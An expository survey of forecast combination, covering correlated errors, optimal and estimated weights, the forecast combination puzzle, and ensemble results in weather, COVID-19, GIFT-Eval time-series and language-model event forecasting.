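Suppose $K$ unbiased forecasts have the same error variance, σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of $r$. The error variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{K}\right).$$

Averaging more forecasts cannot reduce the variance below $r$ times the original. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging five forecasts reduces it to 0.84σ², and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.802σ². With a correlation of 0.3, the figures are 0.44σ² and 0.307σ².

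Forecasters' errors are normally highly correlated because some events surprise everyone and they read the same news. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, examined 1,229 pairs of participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using their forecasts of economic growth since 1980. Only one pair had negatively correlated errors, few had correlations below 0.4, and the most common values were close to one. Paired forecasters also tended to have similar error variances.

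Repeated runs of one model share even more of their errors. Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, forecast the measurements and treatments of intensive-care patients over the next 24 hours. Combining four runs of one neural network, which differed only in their random starting point, reduced the error by 1 to 8 per cent compared with the best run. Combining 14 different models reduced it by a further 4 to 14 per cent.

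### The best weights for two forecasts

Bates and Granger also derived the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. For two unbiased forecasts with error standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $r$, the best weight on the first is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - r\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2} ,$$

and the second gets the rest. The table applies the formula to standard deviations of 1 and 1.2. Inverse-variance weights are a simpler version that treats the correlation as zero.

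| Combination | Weight on the better forecast, r = 0.8 | Error variance | Weight on the better forecast, r = 0.3 | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better forecast alone | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 0.59 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Best weights | 0.92 | 0.997 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

When the forecast errors have a correlation of 0.8, combining the forecasts barely reduces the error variance even with optimal weights, and the equal average is worse than the better forecast alone. At a correlation of 0.3, any reasonable weights reduce the variance by more than a fifth.

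The best weight on the worse forecast becomes negative when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 0.83. At a correlation of 0.95, the best weights are 1.875 and −0.875, which give a variance of 0.88. The worse forecast then helps mainly by cancelling error that the two forecasts share. A linear pool cannot do this because its weights cannot be negative.

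With more than two forecasts, the best weights are proportional to the row sums of the inverse of the error covariance matrix. For 14 forecasts, the covariance matrix contains 105 different variances and covariances, and the forecaster has to estimate all of them from past errors.

### The forecast combination puzzle

In practice, simple averages often match or beat combinations with estimated optimal weights. Robert Clemen documented this in a 1989 review, and James Stock and Mark Watson named it the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and still finds simple averages hard to beat.

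Elliott shows how the puzzle arises in the US survey. He formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters who had all replied in at least 15 of the same quarters. He estimated each group's best weights from the first two thirds of those quarters, sometimes only ten, and tested them on the rest. The estimated weights beat the equal average in every group on the data used for fitting, as they must, but the equal average did better in 64 per cent of groups on the later data.

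### The cost of estimating weights

The proof that the best weights beat equal weights assumes that the forecaster knows them. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to the error she makes when she estimates them. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give a formula for the damage by treating the weight as random. If the estimated weight $\hat w$ is independent of the new forecasts $y_1$ and $y_2$, it adds

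$$\operatorname{var}(\hat w)\,\operatorname{var}(y_1 - y_2)$$

to the variance that a fixed weight equal to its average would give. If the weight is correlated with the forecasts, the combination can also be biased, even when both forecasts are unbiased.

Equal weights also raise the error variance above its minimum, by $(w^* - \tfrac12)^2 \operatorname{var}(y_1 - y_2)$, because they miss the optimal weight $w^*$ by a fixed distance. An estimated weight instead misses it by a random distance that shrinks as data accumulate. With $T$ independent past errors, the random miss adds roughly $1/T$ of the minimum variance.

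For the pair with a correlation of 0.3, equal weights have an expected loss 0.028 higher than the best possible weights, so estimated weights beat equal weights after about 27 past forecasts. At a correlation of 0.8, the difference is 0.093 and estimated weights beat equal weights after about 11. But at that correlation, estimated weights need more than 300 past forecasts to beat the better forecast alone, because even the best possible weights barely improve on it.

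Claeskens and colleagues tested the explanation on a million simulated series, each with 30 observations for estimating the weights. Each value depended on the two before it, and each of the two models forecast the next value from only one of those. They set the models' parameters to their true values, so only the weights had to be estimated. The table gives the error variance of each combination.

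| Error variances of the two forecasts | Equal weights | Estimated inverse-variance weights | Estimated best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 and 1.19 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 1.96 and 1.49 | 1.464 | 1.441 | 1.464 |
| 5.26 and 2.32 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

In the first row, equal weights are the best possible, and estimating them anyway raises the variance by 3 per cent. In the last row, one forecast is much better, and the estimated weights reduce the variance by 16 per cent. The equal average is worse there than the better forecast alone.

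The inverse-variance weights lose almost nothing in the first row and are the best choice in the second. This supports Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore the correlations when estimating weights, because doing so makes the estimates less noisy.

Elliott bounds how much a forecaster could gain by knowing the best weights. He assumes equal error variances, no negative correlations and no negative weights, which roughly fits the survey. The equal average's error variance is then at most 11 per cent above the minimum for three forecasts and 25 per cent for four. Estimating the weights for $m$ forecasts from $T$ past errors adds about $(m-1)/T$ of the minimum variance, or 10 per cent for three forecasts and 20 quarters.

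The 11 per cent limit applies when two of the three forecasters have uncorrelated errors and the third adds nothing. If those two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.4, which is low for the survey, the limit falls to 4.8 per cent, and estimated weights would need about 42 quarters of shared history to break even. Larger groups allow a larger gap in theory, but for ten forecasters it can exceed 100 per cent only if four of them have uncorrelated errors.

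Estimation error is a convincing explanation because it predicts both when the puzzle should occur and when it should disappear. In Elliott's simulations with four forecasts and 40 past errors, the formula implies that estimating the weights raises expected loss by 7.5 per cent. Averaging beat the estimated weights by about 7 per cent when equal weights were optimal, but did 12 per cent worse than them when perfect weights would have beaten averaging by 20 per cent.

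### When conditions change

More history helps only if it still describes the forecasters. Suppose the two forecasters with a correlation of 0.3 swap places, so the better one becomes the worse one. The weights that were best before the swap now give a variance of 0.874, while equal weights still give 0.79. Compared with equal weights, the old weights raise the variance in each period after the swap by three times as much as they reduced it in each period before.

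Hendry and Clements show that averaging can beat estimated weights when all the models are misspecified and the process behind the data shifts. These shifts are also a reason to combine forecasts, since models react to them differently. Weights adapt more slowly at long horizons because, as *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) points out, the loss of a forecast made several periods ahead is known only after those periods have passed.

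A change that affects every member needs a different remedy, because no set of weights between zero and one can correct an error that all the forecasts share. Liu and Vasnev found a correlation of about 0.54 between successive errors of the combined airline forecast. Adding half of last month's error to this month's forecast reduced the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a larger gain than combining had given. The factor of one half is close to the correlation in the same 12 months, so this reduction is probably overstated.

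In their simulations, the errors of both forecasts became much less persistent after a break halfway through the sample. The fixed correction helped before the break but raised the mean squared error by 11 per cent afterwards. In the US survey, the correction often made estimated optimal weights competitive with equal weights one quarter ahead, but its benefits largely disappeared at four quarters.

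### Differences too small to detect

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the puzzle comes partly from how researchers compare combinations. Researchers usually fit each model first and the weights second, then test whether the fitted weights beat equal ones. The loss is nearly flat around the best weights, so even a substantial change in the weights barely changes the loss, and noise from the models' fitted parameters can easily hide the difference.

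One simulation study tested fitted weights against equal ones in a case where the best weight on the first model was 0.25, using half of each sample for fitting and half for testing. With fewer than 1,000 observations in total, the test rejected equal weights in less than half of the simulations, whether the loss was squared error or the negative log score. When the fixed weights were the best, the test almost never rejected them, although its nominal error rate was 5 per cent, so it favours the simple method.

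For the pair with a correlation of 0.3, estimated weights start to improve on equal weights after about 27 past forecasts. But even a forecaster who knew the best weights exactly would need about 420 test forecasts for an even chance of a Diebold-Mariano statistic above 1.96. Between about 27 and 420 forecasts, estimated weights are worth using, but a test will usually find no significant advantage.

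Low statistical power explains why studies fail to find that fitted weights are better. Estimation error, rather than low power, explains why equal weights had the lower error in 64 per cent of Elliott's groups. Both explanations depend on the loss being flat near the best weights, so they are compatible.

Frazier and colleagues recommend fitting the models and weights in one step. They prove that this beats both the two-step method and equal weights in large samples, apart from trivial cases, and they report that it removes the puzzle in an example with S&P 500 returns. The method requires access to the models, so it cannot combine the published forecasts of a survey. It can also do worse in small samples, as a mixture model did when Yao and colleagues compared it with stacking.

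### Poor forecasts in the pool

Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) argue in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that much of the simple average's reputation for robustness comes from careful selection beforehand. Researchers usually discard poor models before they compare combinations, and professional forecasters who do badly tend to drop out of surveys. The forecasts that remain are about equally good, which is when equal weights work best. Qian and colleagues also suspect that researchers rarely report cases where the simple average fails.

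In one example, one forecast uses the correct model and the other is the historical average. If the predictor in the correct model accounts for half of the outcome's variance, the equally weighted average of the two forecasts has an error variance 25 per cent above that of the correct model, however much data accumulates. In such a case, the forecaster should try to match the best single forecast. When each forecast contains information that the others lack, she should look for the best mixture.

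Trying to match the best mixture adds more loss than trying to match the best single forecast. For $K$ forecasts and $T$ periods, the unavoidable excess loss is of order $\log(K)/T$ for the best single forecast and, when $T$ is larger than $K^2$, of order $K\log(1+T/K)/T$ for the best mixture. With 5 forecasts and 200 periods, these expressions are 0.008 and 0.093, although each also has an unknown constant factor. If one forecast is already as good as any mixture, aiming for the best mixture brings the larger excess loss with no benefit. Qian and colleagues propose a method that includes the simple average among the candidates, so that the method can favour it when it does well.

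### Two tests from 2026

In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) avoid estimating weights separately for each series. They combine two standard methods: ARIMA, which forecasts from recent values and recent errors, and exponential smoothing, which updates its estimates of the level, trend and seasonal pattern with each observation. They simulated series that mix the two processes in random proportions, with the same random shocks driving both. A neural network trained on these series learned to forecast the mixture directly.

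They compared it on real data with an equal average of two networks, each trained on only one kind of process.

| Data | Share of series on which the learned combination beat equal weights |
|---|---|
| M4 competition, yearly | 50.7% |
| M4 competition, quarterly | 50.3% |
| Tourism, yearly | 59.1% |
| Tourism, quarterly | 52.9% |
| M1 competition, yearly | 48.2% |
| M1 competition, quarterly | 54.9% |

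The shares of wins are close to 50% on most of the data sets, though they don't measure the size of the gains. The network was trained on a huge number of simulated series, so the result suggests that unequal weights add little when combining two good general-purpose methods on short series.

Fracarolli and Riezler reached a different result with much more data and more varied models. They used records from five intensive-care databases, which ranged in size from 4,490 to 77,115 stays. Their 14 models forecast up to 94 variables, from heart rate to drug doses. The table shows how much each combination reduced the mean squared error compared with the best single model, averaged over the databases.

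| Combination | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Equal weights on the five best models overall | 4.9% |
| Equal weights on the five best models for each variable | 7.0% |
| One set of fitted weights for all variables | 7.1% |
| Fitted weights for each variable, negative values allowed | 4.9% |
| Fitted weights for each variable, not negative and summing to one | 9.2% |

Choosing the members separately for each variable gained about as much as fitting a single set of weights for all variables. Fitting weights for each variable added about two more points, but only with the constraints. Without the constraints, the fitted combination was 1.8 per cent worse than the best single model on one database. The models' errors were highly correlated, so small chance differences between them could lead the unconstrained method to assign large positive and negative weights.

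The weights also varied in sensible ways. In the largest database, the combination for heart rate, which is recorded in most hours, put no weight on repeating the last value. For lactate, a blood measurement recorded about 150 times less often, repeating the last value got the largest weight, 0.29.

Fracarolli and Riezler conclude that the puzzle "does not reproduce here". Fitted weights did beat fixed ones, but a fixed rule that only ranks the models for each variable recovered most of the gain. The clearest case for fitting came when they added a strong new model, a set of decision trees for each variable. The equal average of the enlarged pool was no longer significantly better than this model on any database, and its average error was higher than the model's on four of the five. Fitted weights still reduced the error by 2.9 to 5.9 per cent, although the gain was not significant on one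 database. They added the trees after seeing the first test results, so the second test is slightly less reliable than the first.

### Shrinking towards equal weights

A forecaster does not have to choose between fitted and equal weights. She can use

$$w = (1-s)\,\hat w + s\cdot\tfrac12 ,$$

where $s$ lies between 0 and 1. Shrinking reduces the random part of the miss and brings back some of the fixed part. If $v$ is the variance of the estimated weight, the best value is $s = v/\big(v + (w^* - \tfrac12)^2\big)$. The table uses the pair with a correlation of 0.3 and the large-sample approximation for $v$, which is somewhat too optimistic about fitted weights when there are only ten past forecasts.

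| Past forecasts | Variance, fitted weights | Variance, equal weights | Best shrinkage, s | Variance, shrunk weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.838 | 0.790 | 0.73 | 0.782 |
| 27 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.50 | 0.776 |
| 100 | 0.769 | 0.790 | 0.21 | 0.768 |

Shrinking protects mainly against the large loss from fitting weights to very little data. Its gain over the better of the two extremes is small, and is largest where they tie. The best $s$ depends on the unknown $w^*$, so the forecaster has to guess or estimate it, and her gain will be smaller than the table shows. The Dirichlet prior that Wadsworth and Niemi put on their weights has the same effect when the loss is the CRPS.

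Fitted weights can also be shrunk towards unequal weights. Fracarolli and Riezler shrank towards weights proportional to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and ⅕ for the five best models for each variable. For a variable with $n$ past observations, they gave the fitted weights a share of $n/(n+500)$ and the target the rest. This improved the results on all five databases during development, when they fitted the weights to half of the validation data. In the final test they fitted the weights to twice as much data, and shrinking helped only on the smallest database, by 0.3 points. On another database it worsened the result by 2.4 points, because the target was poor and there were enough data to fit the weights without shrinking.

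As an alternative, Elliott averages every subset of two or more forecasts and keeps the average with the lowest past error. With four forecasts, there are only 11 averages to compare. He tested this method against the equal average and estimated optimal weights on the groups of three from the US survey. It was the worst of the three methods in 12 per cent of groups, against 29 per cent for the equal average and 59 per cent for estimated optimal weights. It was the best in 27 per cent, while the equal average was the best in 45 per cent. It therefore suits a forecaster who cares more about avoiding the worst method than about having the best one most often.

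Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, add the current forecasts to the calculation. One version of their method minimises

$$\sum_i w_i^2 (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2 + \lambda \sum_i (w_i - s_i)^2 ,$$

where $\mu_i$ is forecaster $i$'s current forecast, $\bar\mu$ is the centre of the group and $s_i$ is a prior weight based on past accuracy. The first term reduces the weight of forecasts far from the centre, and λ controls the pull towards the prior weights. For forecasts of 98, 100 and 108 units, equal prior weights and λ = 20, the weights are 0.32, 0.48 and 0.20, and the combined forecast is 101 instead of 102.

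Su and colleagues report lower errors than the leading alternatives on Walmart sales and on the US survey. But a forecast far from the group can be a mistake or the only one that uses important news, and the first term does not distinguish between these cases. Only the prior weights can protect a forecaster who is often right when the group is wrong, so the method needs a record long enough to identify her.

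## Ensembles in weather, epidemic, time-series and event forecasting

Weather services, health agencies and software companies routinely combine forecasts from several models. A combination is worthwhile if it beats the single model the forecaster would otherwise have used. Most studies make a harder comparison, against the member that scored best on the test data, which nobody could have identified in advance. The comparison becomes easier again when the researchers also use the test data to design the combination.

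### Weather

Weather services have long blended physics-based models, which solve equations for the atmosphere, and have recently begun adding AI models, which learn from records of past weather. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) combines one of each for the United Kingdom. The physics-based model, MOGREPS-UK, is a high-resolution Met Office model with 18 runs. The AI model, AIFS-CRPS, has 50 runs and comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which trained it to minimise the CRPS.

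One study combined two models to forecast the midnight temperature at 130 sites, one to five days ahead, from November 2024 to January 2025. For each of 41 temperatures between −10°C and 30°C, it calculated the share of each model's runs above that temperature, then took a weighted average of the two shares, which gives a linear pool. At each lead time, the model with the lower continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) got 80 per cent of the weight.

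MOGREPS-UK had the lower CRPS up to four days ahead, and AIFS-CRPS had the lower score at five days. The blend beat both at every lead time. It also beat both on wind speed, and on temperature in July 2025. The paper shows these gains in charts but does not state their size.

As with squared error, the CRPS of a linear pool equals the weighted average of its members' scores minus a term for their disagreement. In two-day-ahead forecasts, disagreement reduced the CRPS of a blend of MOGREPS-UK and AIFS-CRPS by about 12 per cent. If the disagreement stayed the same, the weaker model's CRPS could be about 60 per cent worse than the better model's before an 80/20 blend stopped beating the better model.

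The reduction was 11 per cent for MOGREPS-UK with IFS, ECMWF's physics model, and 9 per cent for IFS with AIFS-CRPS. The two ECMWF models probably make similar errors because AIFS-CRPS learned from a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produced with IFS. However, accuracy mattered more than diversity in Sop Nkuiate and colleagues' own breakdown, although they stress the value of diverse models. The blend of the two ECMWF models did worst mainly because it left out MOGREPS-UK, the most accurate model. Blending MOGREPS-UK with IFS worked about as well as blending it with AIFS-CRPS.

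A three-model blend of 50 per cent MOGREPS-UK, 30 per cent IFS and 20 per cent AIFS-CRPS gave the largest improvement, especially from the second day on. For longer forecasts, the Met Office's global model replaced MOGREPS-UK. It was less accurate over the UK than either ECMWF model, but the three-model blend still beat the best single model up to eight days ahead.

They used scores from the evaluation period to decide which model got 80 per cent. This is hindsight, but it involves only one choice per lead time, and the better model changed only once.

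Some of the gain may come from having more runs. For a calibrated ensemble, the CRPS computed from 18 runs is about 5.6 per cent worse than that of the distribution the runs are drawn from, and for an 80/20 blend of 18 and 50 runs it is about 3.6 per cent worse. The blend would therefore gain roughly 2 per cent even if the two models had identical distributions. The raw ensembles also tended to be too narrow, and pooling widens them.

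Sop Nkuiate and colleagues used past forecasts to correct the bias and spread of the global Met Office model and AIFS-CRPS at each site, then blended the two with equal weights. Correcting the models first improved the blend, and correcting the blend itself improved it further, mainly at short lead times. The second improvement is expected, because Gneiting and Ranjan proved that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide.

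### Epidemics

In April 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting weekly forecasts from dozens of academic, industry and independent teams. Each team submitted quantiles of its predictive distribution. From mid-2020 the Hub's ensemble took the unweighted median of the teams' values at each quantile level.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored forecasts of weekly deaths up to October 2021 using the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS from a set of quantiles. The ensemble's forecasts were the most consistently accurate at state and national level. Only two-thirds of the 27 individual models beat a naive baseline, and their accuracy varied widely across places and over time.

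The Hub did not weight the teams by their records because of this instability. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2023) compared the median with ensembles that fitted weights to past scores. They recommended the median because the teams' relative accuracy kept changing and some teams occasionally submitted forecasts that did not match the reported data. Fitted weights helped when some teams had a stable record of good forecasts.

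The ensemble was much less useful at turning points. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams. Ensembles did better overall than other approaches, but forecasts generally did worst when cases were rising or falling quickly. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95 per cent intervals. If most teams extrapolate the recent trend, the median of their forecasts misses the turn too.

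The Hub's successors had similar results. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) describes a European hub that covered 32 countries. Its ensemble scored better than 83 per cent of the participating models on cases and 91 per cent on deaths. Using the median instead of the mean made more difference to its scores than any choice of weights.

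For influenza, the CDC's FluSight competition combines forecasts of hospital admissions. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) ranked the ensemble second in the first season and fifth in the next. A few models beat it, but to use those models instead, a health agency would have had to know beforehand which they were. The ensemble also performed worse in periods of rapid change.

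### Time series: from the M competitions to GIFT-Eval

Spyros Makridakis has run the M competitions in forecasting since 1982. In the first, an average of several methods tended to beat the methods it combined. In M4, held in 2018 with 100,000 series, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. The winner merged exponential smoothing with a neural network. The runner-up, FFORMA, used machine learning to weight several standard methods based on features of each series. In M5, on retail sales, the leading entries relied heavily on decision trees and ensembles, according to Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*.

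Many forecasters now start from pretrained models, neural networks trained on very large collections of series. They can forecast a new series without being fitted to it. The standard test is GIFT-Eval, which has more than 144,000 series and 97 tasks. Each task combines a dataset, a frequency and a forecast horizon. The benchmark scores the whole forecast distribution by an approximate CRPS and point forecasts by the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the forecast's error by that of a simple seasonal forecast. Lower is better for both.

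The GIFT-Eval leaderboard also ranks the entries on each task and averages the ranks, which favours combinations. Suppose three specialised models each win a different one of three tasks and finish third and fourth on the other two, while their combination always finishes second. The combination has the best average rank, 2.0 against 2.67, without winning any task. Average ranks also don't show how large the differences between entries are.

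In *TimeCopilot*, Garza and Rosillo (2025) entered a median ensemble of only three pretrained models, all of them strong: Amazon's Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM and NX-AI's TiRex. At each quantile level, the ensemble takes the median of the three forecasts, then makes sure the quantiles are in increasing order. It had the best overall performance among the publicly reproducible entries and used about $24 of computing.

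The same method failed with a different pool in *SYNAPSE* (Das, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which combined six pretrained models, three of them much weaker than the rest. The table gives scores over all of GIFT-Eval.

| Forecast | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai 2 | 0.728 | 0.516 |
| Toto 1.0 | 0.750 | 0.517 |
| Sundial | 0.750 | 0.559 |
| Moirai, large | 0.875 | 0.599 |
| Moirai, base | 0.901 | 0.610 |
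| Moirai, small | 0.946 | 0.650 |
| Mean at each quantile level | 0.771 | 0.523 |
| Median at each quantile level | 0.762 | 0.517 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.738 | 0.507 |
| Synapse | 0.719 | 0.496 |

The median ensemble's MASE was 4.7 per cent worse than Moirai 2's, and its CRPS was about the same. An equally weighted linear pool did better than the mean or the median at each quantile level, but its MASE was still worse than Moirai 2's.

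Synapse is a linear pool whose weights change at every step of the forecast. Each model's weight is inversely proportional to its average CRPS over a recent window. No new outcomes are available during the forecast, so at each step Synapse adds the median of its own combined forecast to the window as if it were the outcome, then recalculates the weights. Models that agree with the combined forecast gain weight, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that this can favour the consensus over a model that correctly disagrees with it.

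Overall, Synapse improved on Moirai 2 by 1.2 per cent on MASE and 3.9 per cent on CRPS. At long horizons it beat the best single model by 3.7 per cent on MASE and 6.5 per cent on CRPS. At short horizons its MASE was slightly worse than Moirai 2's, 0.700 against 0.695.

Das and colleagues argue that far larger gains are possible, because a selector that always picked the most accurate model would switch models at about half of all steps in some fields. But such a selector would need to know the outcomes in advance. With six noisy forecasts, one will usually be close to the outcome by chance, so frequent switching does not show that anyone could predict the switches. Synapse gave its highest weight to the most accurate model at 24 per cent of steps, compared with 17 per cent for a random choice among six models.

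Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026), in *Toto 2.0*, instead learned the weights for an ensemble of ten models: five sizes of Datadog's Toto 2.0, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, TiRex, FlowState and PatchTST-FM. As in FFORMA, decision trees turn features of each input, such as seasonality and autocorrelation, into weights. They trained 20 of these weighting models, one for each combination of frequency and horizon class. On average, the Toto models got 39 per cent of the weight and Chronos-2 got 32 per cent.

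In June 2026 this ensemble ranked first on every GIFT-Eval metric, including a tie for first on raw CRPS. Khwaja and colleagues also adapted the largest Toto model to data that included the benchmark's training set. This single model came second on the average-rank metrics and third on the raw scores.

Thierry and Rochet (2026), in *TW3Cast*, use a fixed table that assigns a forecasting method to each of the 97 tasks. For 16 tasks they use a single model that they had adapted to similar data, and for 54 they use an equally weighted blend of two to four models. For the other 27, they choose the forecast by running a tournament between candidate models on recent training data.

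The system has several protections against selecting a model by luck. An adapted model has seen the series before, so in the tournament its error must be at least 12 per cent lower than the best general model's. If a blend of the two largest models comes within 5 per cent of the winner, the system uses the blend, because a narrow win on past data is usually noise.

On 14 September 2026, TW3Cast was third of 130 entries by average MASE rank, with 19.4. The best single model in its pool, the adapted Toto model, averaged 33.8. The tournament did worse, averaging 38.0, when it chose the forecast for every task. But on the 27 tasks that the table assigns to the tournament, it averaged 19.8 and the best single model averaged 28.1.

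Error fell much less than these ranks suggest. Across the other 70 tasks, the adapted models and blends beat the tournament 69 times, but their median improvement in MASE was only 2.0 per cent. The results also don't separate the benefit of blending from that of adapting the models.

New single models appear every few months, so an ensemble of older ones may not stay ahead. By September 2026 the adapted Toto model had fallen to 23rd by average MASE rank, and no Toto entry was in the top eight. But no pretrained model used on its own was in the top eight either. The developers of all eight except TW3Cast call their entries agentic, meaning that they use agents or language models to reason about, generate or select forecasts. The leader combined Synapse with a system that uses a language model's reasoning. The second-placed entry may or may not be a combination, because its developers had not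 published how it works.

Single models have improved since then. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (October 2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues tested seven recent pretrained models on GIFT-Eval data that they had altered to strengthen trends, seasonal patterns and other features. Google's TimesFM 3.0 was the most accurate on at least five of eight features in every set of tests. They did not test any ensembles, so it is still unclear whether TimesFM 3.0 beats the leading combinations. They also warn that reusing a fixed test set encourages developers to tune their systems to it. This applies to combinations as much as to single models.

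### Event questions answered by language models

Language models can answer questions such as whether a company will announce a stock market listing by July. Strong models often give similar answers, which limits the gain from averaging them.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, measured this on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. They gave the same research material to five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained on other forecasting questions. They scored the forecasts with a rescaled log score, which is 0 for a forecast of 50 per cent and 100 for certainty in the right answer.

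GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave probabilities close to Gemini's. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini improved on the better of the two by at most 0.6 points, whereas adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7 points. Aitchison and colleagues then looked for the best ensemble of five forecasts, with at most three from any one model. Of 101 possible ensembles, the best had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Replacing Grok with the best alternative made the score 1.7 points worse, although Grok ranked only third on its own. Replacing Gemini or GPT-5 made it less than 0.1 points worse.

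These differences are small for a sample of 113 questions. If an event happens that one team gave 30 per cent and another gave 20 per cent, that question alone changes the gap between their average scores by about 0.5 points. Three such questions could account for Grok's contribution. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best team on the same questions they scored it on, and gave no error bars. They treat the order of the contributions as reliable and the sizes as indicative, but with so few questions even the order is uncertain.

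In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether two weaker models combined can match a stronger one. They used forecasts from ForecastBench, which collects questions about future events and scores the answers once the outcomes are known. They sorted 70 language-model forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. In each group, they took the model with the best Brier score on the test half as the benchmark and tried every pair of the other models, for a total of 1,121 pairs across the groups.

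| How the pair was combined | Groups with a pair that matched or beat the benchmark | Share of all pairs that did so | Share of pairs that matched or beat both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fitted weights | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Log-odds, fitted weights | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Simple average | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Average of log-odds | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |

The first column of results is the most favourable to combinations, because Peng and colleagues used the test scores to find the best of about 70 pairs in each group. The second is closer to what a forecaster could expect from a pair chosen without seeing those scores. By that measure, 72 per cent of pairs did worse than the benchmark even with fitted weights, and 94 per cent did worse with a simple average. Peng and colleagues also used the test scores to choose the benchmark, which favours it.

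The weights in the fitted linear combination do not have to sum to one. With weights of 0.45 each, two forecasts of 80 per cent become 72 per cent, so the method can correct exaggerated probabilities as well as combine them. The main comparison did not apply this kind of correction to the benchmark. In a control experiment, Peng and colleagues found that correcting single models could not generally explain the gains.

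Fitted pairs did especially well on finance questions, where the benchmarks had Brier scores of 0.210 to 0.247, little better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50 per cent would get. The benchmarks were harder to beat on politics questions, where they scored 0.075 to 0.111. Larger pools added little, with successful combinations in 12 groups for three models and 11 for four or five.

The data split may slightly favor the fitted weights. Some ForecastBench questions have several related parts, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or in only one. In the main experiment, Peng and colleagues assigned these parts to training and test data at random, so parts of the same question could appear in both. The effect is probably small because they fitted only two weights.

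The least favourable result comes from a venture tournament. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked 19 language models to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. While the fundraising was still under way, each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order. Its ranking ordered the projects by the number of comparisons they won. Each model's score was the rank correlation between its ranking and the money raised, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

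| Forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |
| All three models | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the best human expert | 0.67 |
| Best human expert | 0.45 |

Every ensemble of three or more forecasters did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and ensembles did progressively worse as they included weaker models. The only pair that improved on its better member was Gemini with GPT-5 Mini, and the gain was not statistically significant. Csaszar and colleagues conclude that choosing the best model is better than averaging for this task.

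### Why the results differ

Weak members explain several of the failures. By the decomposition of squared error, an equal average of two probability forecasts has a better Brier score than the better forecast only if the mean squared difference between them is more than twice the gap between their scores. If the scores are 0.10 and 0.12, the root-mean-square difference must exceed 20 percentage points. Few pairs of good models disagree that much, which would explain why simple averages so rarely beat the benchmark on ForecastBench. Weak members would also explain why the median ensemble worked for Garza and Rosillo, who used three strong models, but failed for Das and colleagues, who used six models, three of them weak.

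Fitted weights can reduce this problem, and the studies where they worked had plenty of data to estimate them. Peng and colleagues had at least 500 training questions per group, and the Toto ensemble learned from GIFT-Eval's training series. In the US COVID-19 forecasts, where the teams' relative accuracy kept changing, the unweighted median was the better choice.

Correlated errors matter most when the members are about equally good. In the venture tournament, the rankings from different versions of GPT-5 had correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Two of the three models in the top ensemble were GPT-5 versions, so the second added little new information and reduced Gemini's share of the average from a half to a third. The weather blend combined models that two organisations had developed independently, but nearly all the epidemic teams made the same errors at turning points.

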